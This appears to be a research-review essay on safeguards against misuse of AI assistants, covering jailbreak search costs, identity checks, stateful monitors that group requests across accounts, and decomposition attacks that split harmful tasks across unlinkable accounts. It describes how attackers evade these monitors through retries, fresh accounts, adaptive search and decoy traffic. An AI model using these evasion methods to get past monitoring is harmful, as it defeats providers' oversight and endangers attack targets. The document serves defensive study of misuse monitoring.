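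The second test needs doing only once for a given set of identity checks, and earlier studies may already supply the answer.

The next step is to work out how the lost time affects the chance of causing harm. Suppose that without safeguards an attacker gets v useful answers a day, and so needs q/v days to get q answers. Let E(q) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards, including delays from bans. If S(t) is the chance of causing the harm after t days of effort, then

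S_with safeguards(q/v + E(q)) = S_without safeguards(q/v).

An attacker who can open more accounts makes the same progress, but later. For example, getting 50 answers at five a day takes 10 days without safeguards. If finding jailbreaks adds 12 days and four bans add two days each, it takes 30 days. Someone willing to spend only 20 days would give up before getting all 50 answers.

The expected harm per year is then

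n · D · ∫ S(t) w(t) dt,

where n is the number of people who try each year, D is the damage from each success, and w(t) describes how long these people are willing to keep trying. A developer can compare the result with an estimate of the harm that would occur if the assistant didn't exist. Longer delays reduce the risk most if many attackers would give up within that extra time.

Delays also give the developer time to respond. In the example, the developer updates its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, so an attacker who needs several days to replace an account may find that the old prompt no longer works. The developer also commits to improving its safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk approaches its limit. In one simulation, the risk passed that limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared.

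Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that attackers care only about the time an attack takes, which leaves out their fear of being reported to the police. They also warn that the argument is hard to make when a few answers could cause serious harm, since the attacker may finish before the developer can react. The toy model also covers individual novices, whereas the companies behind the distillation campaigns had far more money and staff.

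The illustrative search would cost $16,830 in queries and accounts, more than half of the novice's maximum budget. The novice would also need to reproduce an attack that took specialists months to develop.

### How can a provider make accounts harder to replace?

A provider can make accounts more expensive to replace by requiring new users to prepay. If it requires $5 of credit and doesn't refund it after a ban, an attacker banned after 40 cheap queries loses almost all of the $5. Over 16,500 accounts, that adds about $82,500 to the attacker's costs. An honest customer loses nothing because they can spend the credit over time. However, criminals may pay with stolen cards, and some people who would use a free service can't afford to pay or have no suitable card.

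Identity checks could raise the price of another account much further. Anthropic is introducing them for some uses, such as access to certain capabilities, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The verification company Persona carries out the check, for which the user must have a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also requires identity or age verification for some accounts, and may deactivate an account if the user doesn't complete the check.

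If a provider accepts each identity only once, the attacker in the illustration needs 16,500 different people or convincing forgeries. At an illustrative price of $50 per verified account, the accounts would cost $825,000. Even a much lower number of flags per account would make such a search expensive, provided the person can't reuse the same document after a ban.

Verifying every user would burden many people who pose no danger. The alternative is to require verification only for the most sensitive uses, as Anthropic does with its programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Users outside the programmes face stricter classifiers, while approved professionals can work with fewer false positives.

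These programmes need to check applicants especially carefully, because an attacker who gets in faces weaker safeguards and each attempt is more likely to succeed. The distillation campaigns show that special access attracts fraud. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since strengthened verification for all three.

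### Objections to identity checks

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that when Anthropic introduced identity checks, some users worried about how it might store and use their data. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them. But Anthropic's staff can view the records when they need to, for example to review an appeal, and the company may have to disclose data in response to a valid legal demand.

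The concern is stronger for a chatbot than for many other services because people discuss their health, politics and private lives with it, and an identity check links a legal name to an account that may contain those conversations. OpenAI also uses Persona, to confirm the ages of adults its system has mistaken for teenagers, so a leak at Persona could affect customers of both companies.

Identity checks also exclude people who lack accepted documents. Anthropic rejects expired or damaged documents, temporary paper IDs, and digital IDs such as mobile driving licences. It allows several attempts and offers a way to ask for help, but neither is enough for someone who has no accepted document. A determined criminal may be able to buy a stolen document more easily than an honest person without papers can get a genuine one.

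Stolen identities are also hard to account for in a safety case. A red team can't legally buy a stranger's passport to test whether it works, so Clymer and colleagues leave such methods to expert judgement. An attacker can also avoid the identity check by buying an account that somebody else has verified. Such a market already exists in finance, where DomainTools describes a fraud shop that openly sells "verified accounts" and lists payment services and banks among its products.

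Stricter checks make a wrongful ban worse, because an honest person can't open a new account under the same name. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a computer science student describes losing access to study notes and research conversations, and waiting days for an answer to an appeal. The student blames a fault that had led OpenAI to deactivate other accounts by mistake. This is one person's report, but it shows what a user can lose. Anthropic reduces the loss by letting banned users export their data, though it may restrict this depending on the violation.

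A verified customer can also pass on requests from many people the provider has never checked. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. But it allows businesses to build their own products on its API, and violations by their users can count towards the warning threshold for the whole business account. Unless Anthropic bans the business, which would also cut off its honest customers, it has to rely on the business to find and block the attacker.

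## Can a provider recognise one attacker across conversations and accounts?

A provider can sometimes recognise an attack without knowing who is behind it. Someone searching for a jailbreak usually sends many similar requests, and these stay similar when the person opens a new chat or switches accounts. Stateful monitoring therefore judges each request together with related earlier ones, possibly from other conversations and accounts. In tests, it stopped standard automated searches almost completely, but attackers who adapt to it can succeed again. It also blocks some honest users' requests and reduces their privacy.

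### Origins in image recognition

An image classifier, a model that labels pictures, can mislabel a photo after changes too slight for a person to notice. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier finds such changes by trial and error, sending thousands of nearly identical pictures and checking the labels.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting an attacker's repeated attempts instead of trying to recognise the altered picture. Their detector turned each picture into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar-looking pictures got similar numbers. It then measured the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar ones the same user had already sent. If the average fell below a threshold, the service would cancel the account. The researchers set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary pictures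 would trigger it 0.1% of the time.

Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, provided the attacker kept opening accounts. One took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the other took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is about as often as this detector can manage, because it needs 50 earlier pictures to compare and clears the user's record after each detection. If the attacker loses an account with every detection, and each account costs $1, the accounts needed to alter a single photo cost $288 or $6,377, depending on the attack.

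The defence therefore gets weaker as accounts get cheaper. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Blacklight* that attackers have plenty of accounts, and compared each picture with those from all users. Blacklight reduces a picture to a fingerprint, a small set of codes computed from its contents, and rejects the picture if the fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one, so it doesn't need to ban anybody. It detected most attacks within two to six queries and cut the success rate of persistent attackers to 0%. The same attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' detector.

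Blacklight works because ordinary users rarely send nearly identical pictures. There are exceptions, such as stills from a security camera, which *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists among the harmless images that such defences may flag. The paper is one sign that research on the image version of the problem continues.

Blacklight's perfect record ended after three years, when Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, raised the success rate of the best attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% against four defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector. The new attacks used each rejection or ban as a clue to which pictures counted as too similar. Earlier tests had included attackers who disguised their pictures to look less alike, but using the defence's responses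 in this way was new. The attacks also succeeded most of the time against several modified versions of the defences.

### Why text is harder to compare

An attacker can reword a request completely, so a monitor has to compare the meanings of requests. Sabolić and colleagues point out that honest users also send similar requests all the time. If ten thousand students ask about the same chemistry homework, their messages may be as alike as those in an attack. A monitor therefore has to find groups of similar requests and determine whether each group is harmful.

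*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-copies of requests that the service has already refused, and calls them a strong indicator of iterative jailbreaking. Homework questions would rarely trigger this signal, but a biologist who keeps rephrasing a wrongly blocked question might. The biologist and an attacker may have similar records after five attempts. The difference is obvious after five thousand, but an attacker who needs only a few attempts will have finished by then.

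#### Keeping a record for each account

The simplest kind of stateful monitor stores what each account has sent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. A monitor that read only a user's most recent messages failed when the attacker sent enough harmless messages to push the attack's requests out of its view. The paper then tried keeping up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, however old, and having a second model read them together.

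They scored the monitor by how often it ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, keeping the record raised the score from 71% to 86%. With a smaller model they had trained for the task, the score rose only from 76% to 79%. Harmless filler no longer pushed the evidence out of the record, but it still raised the false-positive rate considerably.

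Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose keeping a checklist for each user instead of messages. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. A phishing attack, for example, needs a web page that captures passwords and code that sends emails. After each session, the monitor ticks the components that the user obtained. If u is the user's record and s is the session's, both written as strings of 0s and 1s, the new record is

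u OR s,

which has a 1 wherever either string had one. The monitor flags the user when the record contains a set share of the components of any one attack. Harmless sessions add no ticks and can't remove any, so filler doesn't weaken the evidence.

The checklist suits decomposition attacks better than repeated jailbreak attempts. A failed attempt produces no component, so someone could fail a thousand times and still have nothing checked off. Some honest users would also complete the checklist, since a web developer, for example, may well need both a login page and code that sends emails.

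Both methods assume that the attacker stays with one account. On many services attackers can replace accounts cheaply, so a monitor meant to withstand a determined attacker has to compare accounts with each other.

### Grouping requests from every account

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while the service is running. It handles each new request in four steps:

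1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into a vector, so that conversations with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. Software compares this vector with the average vector of each existing group. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
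4. If the request is suspicious in itself, or its group has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, a second model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

The monitor decides whether a group has collected enough by adding up its k highest scores. It calls the second model if

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k > T,

where T is a threshold that the researchers set using separate data. Each of these scores must also exceed a minimum. Suppose that the standard monitor refuses requests that score 0.8 or more, that k is 4 and that T is 1.5. Four requests from four accounts, each scoring 0.4, would all get past the standard monitor, but their sum of 1.6 would trigger a review.

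Using groups also keeps the monitor fast. Comparing each request with every earlier conversation would take too long on a busy service, so the monitor compares it only with the group averages, which are far fewer. The second model is the slow part, but it runs on only a small share of requests. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the standard monitor.

#### How many attacks did it catch?

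For the test, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weaker model coordinated a stronger one. The weaker model received a difficult hacking exercise and passed small tasks, phrased as ordinary engineering work, to fresh copies of GPT-5.2. It solved none of the exercises alone but solved 37% with this help. The conversations in one such attack make up a campaign. They mixed 50 campaigns into harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents, and repeated the test five times with different traffic.

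| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85% | 4.3% |

The stateful monitor did better at both traffic levels, but attacks were harder to find when they were rarer. To catch about 85% of campaigns, it had to interrupt roughly 3% of harmless conversations when these outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, and 4.3% when the ratio was a hundred to one.

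On a real service, attacks are probably much rarer still. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with a 1.5% false-positive rate would interrupt about 15,000 harmless conversations in every million, and at most 100 harmful ones. More than 99% of the interruptions would affect honest users. This is a reason to treat a flag as grounds for a closer look, not as proof of an attack. It is not a reason to go back to the standard monitor, which has the same problem at this setting and catches fewer attacks.

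Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, even if others had already succeeded. They also told the monitor to treat hacking exercises as forbidden, although students and professionals use them legitimately. The harmless traffic was mainly general coding and web tasks, so the false-positive rates don't show how often the monitor would interrupt people who work in security.

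### One long chat or many short ones

Attackers are much harder to detect when they spread a task over several conversations. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, at modest false-positive rates, the standard monitor caught nearly every attack that split a task into steps within a single conversation, but only about 20% of attacks that spread the steps over separate contexts.

The model itself may also refuse less often when an attacker spreads a project across conversations. Isak and Dressman split two harmful projects into small tasks and gave them to nine models. They counted an attack as successful if the answers together covered at least half of what the project needed. On average, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the tasks were in one prompt, 26% when they followed each other in one conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own conversation. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro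 and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

A conversation limit that forces an attacker out of a long chat pushes them towards the arrangement that worked best for attackers in both experiments, unless the provider can connect the new chat to the old one.

#### Two months of attempts to defeat the monitor

Brown and colleagues then had six red-teamers attack successive versions of their monitor for two months. The red-teamers made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspiciousness scores and the groups and, unlike real attackers, could wipe the monitor's memory of their activity.

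They found two weaknesses. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and ambiguous material stayed in a group's record for too long, which caused false positives. In response, the researchers let the monitor consult several related groups at once and kept only the most suspicious, non-duplicate entries as evidence. The monitor caught 82% (528 of 644) of the sessions in which the red-teamers tried to mislead the second model with fake approvals, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation.

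The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not expected. The red-teamers tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak, even after switching user IDs, so the second model could see several variations side by side. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions.

Within one conversation, this effect soon stopped. The monitor flagged more requests when the conversation already contained 2,000 to 8,000 tokens than when it contained fewer than 2,000, but further length made no difference. This may be partly because the second model's instructions describe repetition within one session as weaker evidence than repetition across sessions. Long conversations may therefore contain more evidence than this monitor used.

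#### What this means for ending a chat

A monitor that checks each conversation separately has to detect the attack again, without evidence from earlier ones, whenever the attacker starts a new conversation. If it compares conversations instead, each restart adds a session to the record, and the next attempt becomes more likely to fail.

Recognising an attacker across chats and accounts could stop their overall chance of success from growing with each new chat. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. If a service ends each chat after 20 attempts, the attacker has an 18% chance of success in the first chat and the same chance again in every later one. If a monitor instead recognises the attack after 20 attempts and blocks all related requests from then on, the overall chance stays at 18%, however many chats and accounts the attacker opens. This holds only while the monitor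 keeps recognising new requests as related.

Combining the two defences creates a risk for honest users. Someone whose chat ends by mistake will probably open another and ask again. If the monitor treats repetition across chats as stronger evidence of an attack than repetition within one, the second attempt will look more suspicious than it would have in the original chat. A provider that uses such a monitor therefore has another reason to end chats sparingly.

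### Can grouping stop an automated search?

Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for divided tasks, and Sabolić and colleagues adapted it to iterative attacks. In the adapted version, a second model reviews a group of requests once it contains five different ones. If the model judges the group harmful, the monitor blocks every later request assigned to it.

The researchers chose 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, most of them because they were hard to get past a classifier. They tested PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack by Davies and colleagues. PAIR could send up to 9,600 queries per harmful request and Boundary Point Jailbreaking up to 250,000. The only feedback either attack received was whether the defence had blocked each query.

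| Attack | Success against a stateless classifier | Success against the stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| First prompts from PAIR, without refinement | 60% | 11% |

The last row shows that the monitor can also stop an attacker who tries many different prompts without learning from the results. Each prompt is a fresh chance to get past a stateless classifier, but the stateful monitor soon detects that the prompts are all requests for the same thing.

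In this experiment, an attack counted as successful if it got a harmful request past the defence. No model then answered the request, so the figures measure how well the defence filters requests, not how often an attacker would get useful help.

PAIR's 9% success rate also depends on how much effort the attacker and defender make. With better instructions and settings, the rate rose to about 26%, and to 49% with ten times as many queries. The researchers then improved the instructions for the classifier that reads single requests, which cut the stronger attack's success rate to 0% on the 15 harmful requests they retested, without blocking more harmless traffic.

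Attackers who adapted to the grouping regained success rates of up to 100%. The image defences had also failed once attackers found a better way to adapt. The figures of 0% and 9% are for attackers who don't adapt to the monitor. They still matter in practice, because many attackers use ready-made tools and may not know that a monitor is comparing their requests. Adapting also takes skill, but once somebody publishes an adapted tool, less skilled attackers can use it too.

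#### What the experiment left out

The monitor had access only to the text of the requests. A real provider may also know which account sent each request, when the account was opened and how the customer pays. This could help it connect requests that look different, or recognise that similar requests are harmless when they come from long-standing customers with no connection to each other. Sabolić and colleagues note that defences which link requests in other ways may not have the weaknesses they found.

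They also built the defence from general-purpose models given written instructions, whereas the strongest classifiers now in use were trained for the task. They attacked only their own versions of the defence, not a deployed service, and did not measure what the defence would cost to run. Only one of the 35 requests concerned chemistry or biology, an area where providers particularly want to prevent misuse.

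Training a monitor to link fragments of the same harmful aim may reduce false positives. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give such fragments similar vectors, even when they concern different subjects. Their system uses no account data. It detected more than 76% of harmful aims in a decomposition test while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, it blocked a request after the attacker had received one or two answers.

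TwinGate achieves this speed by blocking a request as soon as it closely resembles a single earlier request, as measured by its trained model. Requiring three such matches reduced the share of harmful aims detected from 77% to 51%. The low false-positive rate is promising, but Sun and colleagues used the same methods to produce the fragments for training and testing, and real attackers may divide their tasks differently. The test also covered only decomposition, so the results don't show how TwinGate would handle thousands of variations of one jailbreak.

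### Honest users in the wrong group

Sabolić and colleagues' monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times the stateless classifier's 0.35%. At these rates, the monitor would wrongly block somebody who sends 50 harmless requests a day almost twice a day, and the classifier would do so about once every six days. The monitor's rate could be higher on a real service, because the researchers removed borderline material, including mild profanity and role-play, from the harmless traffic.

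A user wrongly blocked by a stateless classifier can often get through by rewording the request. Rewording is less likely to help when a grouping monitor blocks a whole group, because the new request may well join the same group. Requests from other people interested in the same subject may well join it too, so wrongful blocks are concentrated on certain topics, and the average error rate understates their effect on people who work on those topics.

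The provider can adjust how similar two requests must be to share a group. If it accepts loose similarity, more harmless requests end up in large groups that the second model judges harmful. If it requires close similarity, an attack splits into many small groups and becomes harder to detect. Sabolić and colleagues found no setting that removed this trade-off.

Attackers can also deliberately get honest users blocked. In one test, an attacker who sent 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic, raised the share of harmless requests that the monitor blocked by 5.2 percentage points. The attacker can choose which subject to disrupt. Somebody could use this attack to harm a provider, or to pressure it into switching the monitor off, without ever jailbreaking the model.

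If a provider also counted every block towards an account ban, people could lose their accounts because of what strangers had sent. A safer rule would be to count only requests that look harmful alone or together with the same account's other requests, and to use the verdict on the group as a reason for human review.

#### Ways to reduce the damage

Brown and colleagues' original monitor is more selective than the version Sabolić and colleagues tested. In the original, the second model judges the new request using the group's record, so it can allow a harmless request even if the group contains harmful ones. This takes more computing because the second model has to process more requests.

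TwinGate uses a second model, with only general training, to compare the literal meaning of a new request with earlier ones. If it finds a near-copy, the system repeats its earlier decision without further checks, so a common harmless question that once passed will keep passing. But if a harmful request gets through once, near-copies of it may get through as well.

A provider could also give more weight to account information when it has any. Ten similar requests are more suspicious if they come from ten new accounts created on the same day than if they come from ten people who have been customers for several years. Without such information, the provider may be unable to tell one attacker with ten accounts from ten independent users, because both can produce exactly the same requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this limit.

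### What do providers run?

Sabolić and colleagues describe providers' current safety classifiers as mostly stateless, although some smaller classifiers keep track of a user's requests. Providers also track past violations in simpler ways, such as counting them towards a warning or suspension.

Anthropic researchers have also developed two tools that can reveal patterns no single conversation shows. Clio summarises millions of conversations, groups them by subject and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which helps analysts see how people use the models. Hierarchical summarisation condenses many summaries into an account of one user's activity and flags possible harm.

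Such tools can discover an attack after it has happened. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. A provider that finds a campaign this way can ban the accounts and improve its classifiers, but the attackers keep the answers they already have. To block the answers, a monitor must work within seconds, and regrouping all past conversations for each new request is too slow and expensive.

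### The privacy cost of comparing chats

A monitor that compares users has to keep some record of what they wrote. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Their detector kept a short vector for each picture instead of the picture. Blacklight stored only fingerprints, computed with one-way functions that make the original very hard to recover.

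Fingerprints of this kind don't work well for text, because rewording a request completely changes its fingerprint. A text monitor has to store data that preserves the meaning of requests, and storing enough meaning to reveal an attack also retains some information about honest users.

Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps excerpts from suspicious conversations and shows them to the second model when it reviews a related request. One person's chat can therefore affect whether the service answers someone else. No human has to read the excerpts, but if a person appeals against a block based on one and asks why it happened, the provider can't fully explain without revealing what another user wrote.

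| What the monitor stores | What it can recognise | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Near-identical content | Low |
| Checklists of components | Known kinds of attack by one user | Moderate, as they show what each user obtained |
| Vectors | Similar meanings, including reworded requests | Moderate, as they reveal the subject |
| Summaries | Shared aims | Higher, though details can be left out |
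| Excerpts | Shared aims, with the original wording as evidence | Highest |

Summaries may be a workable compromise. Sabolić and colleagues built a second monitor, modelled on Clio, in which the reviewing model read only short summaries of requests. In their test, it still reduced the success rate of standard Boundary Point Jailbreaking to 0%. But summaries can still contain private facts, and writing one for every request takes extra computing.

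Leaving out account data, as TwinGate does, makes stored requests harder to connect to a person. The requests still aren't anonymous, since people often mention their names, employers or symptoms. Leaving out this data also means the monitor lacks information that could clear an honest user.

The provider must also decide how long to keep the records. Blacklight's designers suggested clearing them every day or two. They estimated that an attacker who paused until each daily reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack, according to the 2023 study by Feng and colleagues. Daily clearing works when an attack needs thousands of similar queries. But a jailbreaker who needs only 50 attempts could finish within a month at two a day, and records cleared every night would never contain more than two of those attempts. To catch this person, the provider would have to keep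 records of everyone's suspicious requests for weeks.

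## What can be defended when accounts cannot be linked to a person?

A monitor that compares requests from different accounts can detect that the requests are related, but it can't identify who reads the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, published by researchers at Johns Hopkins University in August 2026, works out how this limits the defender. The paper covers decomposition attacks in which each account may ask for only one harmless-looking part of a harmful task.

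### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose a harmful task has three parts, and three accounts each ask for one part. Honest people also ask for each of these things. The accounts could belong to a single attacker who puts the answers together, or to three strangers who never share anything. Either way, the provider receives the same text from the same accounts in the same order.

Any rule based on this record leads to the same decisions in both worlds. Allowing all three requests lets the attack succeed in the first world, while blocking any of them means refusing an honest user in the second. Blocking everything stops the attack, but the provider still can't tell which world it is in.

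More analysis of the requests doesn't help. The provider could use another model to summarise them, score them for suspicion or read the draft answers, but the results all derive from the requests, so they would be the same in both worlds. The researchers also assume the defender can link accounts by timing, network routing and other data, so the argument concerns only accounts that remain unlinked. It doesn't cover independent evidence, such as a reliable identity check, which could differ between the two worlds.

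### The cost of stopping a single attempt

The provider can still stop attacks if it is willing to refuse some honest users. An attacker needs every part of the task, so the provider only has to block one, and it can choose the part that the fewest honest users want. If 10 honest users want part A, 40 want part B and 100 want part C, blocking every request for A stops the attack and refuses 10 honest requests.

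With many tasks to protect, let D be the number of harmless requests that the provider must block to stop every task. It is the sum, over all tasks, of the harmless requests for the least-wanted part. Let B be the number of harmless requests that the provider actually blocks, on average. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from honest ones, the minimum attack success rate is

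max(0, 1 − B/D).

In the example, D is 10. A provider that blocks two harmless requests on average can reduce the attacker's success to 80% at best. It does this by blocking all requests for A with a probability of 20% and otherwise blocking nothing. No cleverer rule can do better, because the attacker's request could be any of the 11 requests for A. A 20% chance of blocking it means also blocking, on average, 20% of the other ten, which is two harmless requests.

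The formula assumes that the provider knows exactly which part each request would supply, which favours the defender, but also that no two tasks share a part, which favours the attacker. In the researchers' data, stopping every task meant blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests for the same parts. When they merged parts so that tasks shared 80% of them, the share blocked fell to 13.4%, because one block could stop more than one attack.

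### Returning users and new accounts

The 17.5% figure applies when honest users, like the attacker, arrive through new accounts. If honest users keep returning through accounts the provider recognises, the provider can allow those accounts and block the first request from each new one. In the most favourable case, all the harmless requests for a part come from one recognisable source, such as a single company, and the provider wrongly blocks only the first. Stopping all 91 tasks in the data then means blocking 91 of the 11,393 harmless requests, or 0.8%.

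Real traffic probably lies between these extremes. The researchers generated 800 random ways of grouping honest users and let a rule of this kind block 1% of the harmless requests. The attack success rate had a median of 80% and was between 36% and 91% in nine out of ten groupings. An attacker who buys old accounts, or opens new ones and waits, could weaken the rule.

The rule also puts the burden on new customers. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable in a model of an online community where people can change their names freely. Members meet at random and either cooperate or cheat, and a cheater can come back under a new name. The best stable arrangement makes newcomers accept bad treatment until they have built up a record. If full cooperation gives everyone an average payoff of 1, this arrangement gives

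1 − α/(2 − α),

where α is the share of members who leave and are replaced in each round. With 10% turnover the payoff is about 0.95, and with 20% it is about 0.89. Members of this community deal with each other and not with a provider, so the numbers don't carry over, but a fast-growing AI service would also have many newcomers to distrust.

### What retries change

An attacker can try again after a block, and so can an honest user. Let R be the maximum number of attempts at each part, and β the share of harmless requests for these parts that the provider blocks, counting retries. Let d be the share it would have to block to stop every task if nobody retried. The minimum attack success rate is then

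max(0, 1 − β / (d(R − (R − 1)β))).

If β = 1% and d = 5%, the minimum with one attempt is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 80%. With five attempts (R = 5), R − (R − 1)β is 5 − 0.04 = 4.96, so the minimum rises to 1 − 0.01/(0.05 × 4.96), or about 96%. The table also applies the formula to the two extremes from the data, keeping β at 1%.

| Attempts per part | Returning users, d = 0.8% | Intermediate case, d = 5% | New accounts, d = 17.5% |
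|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 16 | 92% | 99% | 99.6% |

The attacker succeeds more often because the provider has to block the same part every time the attacker asks for it. Each honest user who wants that part is then also blocked R times instead of once. If the provider may block only 1% of requests, it can therefore refuse far fewer people.

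This result depends on how one counts the harm to honest users. Suppose the provider counts only people who never get an answer, and let f be their share. The minimum becomes

max(0, 1 − f/d),

which doesn't depend on R. With f = 1% and d = 5%, the minimum stays at 80% however often the attacker tries. Retries therefore don't defeat an ideal defender by themselves. They make a cap on blocked requests stricter: in a case very close to the table's middle column, a 1% cap with 16 attempts let the provider completely refuse only 0.063% of honest users.

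Real monitors have a further weakness, because they fail to recognise some versions of a request. If the best version of the request for part i gets through with probability r_i, an attacker with R independent attempts at each part obtains all of them with probability

∏ [1 − (1 − r_i)^R].

If an attack has three parts, each with an independent 50% chance of success per attempt, the chance that all three have succeeded is 12.5% after one attempt at each and 91% after five. The attacker can find the best version by watching which requests get through. The provider learns much less from the same decisions, because it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

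### The experiment with ten policies

To test the theory, the researchers wrote 500 programming tasks related to cyberattacks and ran the resulting code only in a sealed environment. They kept a task if DeepSeek's commercial service refused it outright, a smaller model without refusals couldn't complete it alone, and the smaller model could split it into requests that the service answered with working code. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, 91 also had at least ten matching harmless requests for every part.

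Language models, not real users, wrote these 11,393 matching requests by recasting the attacker's requests in innocent settings. Automatic tests confirmed that the answers supplied the same working function. The researchers rotated which request in each matching set counted as the attacker's, so that a policy couldn't succeed by recognising particular wording.

They tested ten policies on 21 of the 91 tasks and on 23 further tasks of kinds the defences had not encountered. One policy did nothing. Eight were defences a provider could build, including adapted versions of TwinGate and of the grouping monitor by Brown and colleagues. The tenth was given information on exactly which part each request would supply. An acceptable policy could block at most 1% of the matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table shows six of the ten, with one attempt per part.

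| Policy | Attack success, familiar kinds of task | Matching requests blocked | Attack success, new kinds of task | Matching requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier for single requests | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0.3% |
| Running summary of related requests | 98% | 0.6% | 3% | 65% |
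| Exact knowledge of parts, one record for all accounts | 0% | 22% | 0% | 25% |

In this test, no policy that stayed within both caps reduced attack success below 97%. Attack success was 100% against the grouping monitor and TwinGate because their settings blocked nothing; the researchers found no useful setting within the caps. The policy with exact knowledge stopped every attack, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the matching requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, attackers with new accounts succeeded every time.

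For comparison, the researchers gave another policy the one fact a provider lacks, which is who combines the answers. That policy stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests. Knowing who was behind the accounts would therefore have closed the gap, but a better understanding of the requests would not.

#### Attackers who retry and learn

The researchers also tested the defences under favourable conditions, against an attacker who followed a fixed plan. Two simple policies stayed within the caps in most versions of this test and held average attack success to 9% and 0% respectively. Letting the attacker retry once raised both figures to about 99%.

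In another simulation, the attacker could choose from a fixed set of ways to present, pad and send each request, and saw only whether the service allowed or blocked it. The attacker used Thompson sampling, a standard method for favouring the options that have worked best so far while still trying others. Across 3,072 combinations of conditions, the attacker's median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who always used the same option. Knowing each option's chance of success in advance would have raised the rate only to 99.8%.

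A provider that regularly changed its monitor would force the attacker to learn again. The researchers kept the defences fixed while the attacker learned, so they didn't test how much this would help.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Some of the defences had little chance of succeeding in these tests. Four of them relied on the same small language model as a judge, which read only the first 400 characters of each request. The typical matching request was over 6,000 characters long and opened with standard background text, so the part the judge read almost never included the actual question. The adapted TwinGate processed less than 5% of each request. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the best available monitors would recognise the parts of an attack.

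The researchers repaired TwinGate's input and removed the background text for the other defences. None of the scores then distinguished the attacker's original requests from harmless ones much better than chance, as the theory predicts. TwinGate still had no useful setting within the caps. In an earlier test by Sun and colleagues, TwinGate cut adaptive attackers' success rate to 18%, but that test did not include honest users who wanted exactly the same parts.

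Protection depends heavily on how many honest users make requests matching the attacker's. With one matching request for each of the attacker's, the policy based on running summaries held attack success on new kinds of task to 40% after one attempt and 84% after five. With nearly 12, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. A provider can therefore protect a task better when it depends on something few honest people need.

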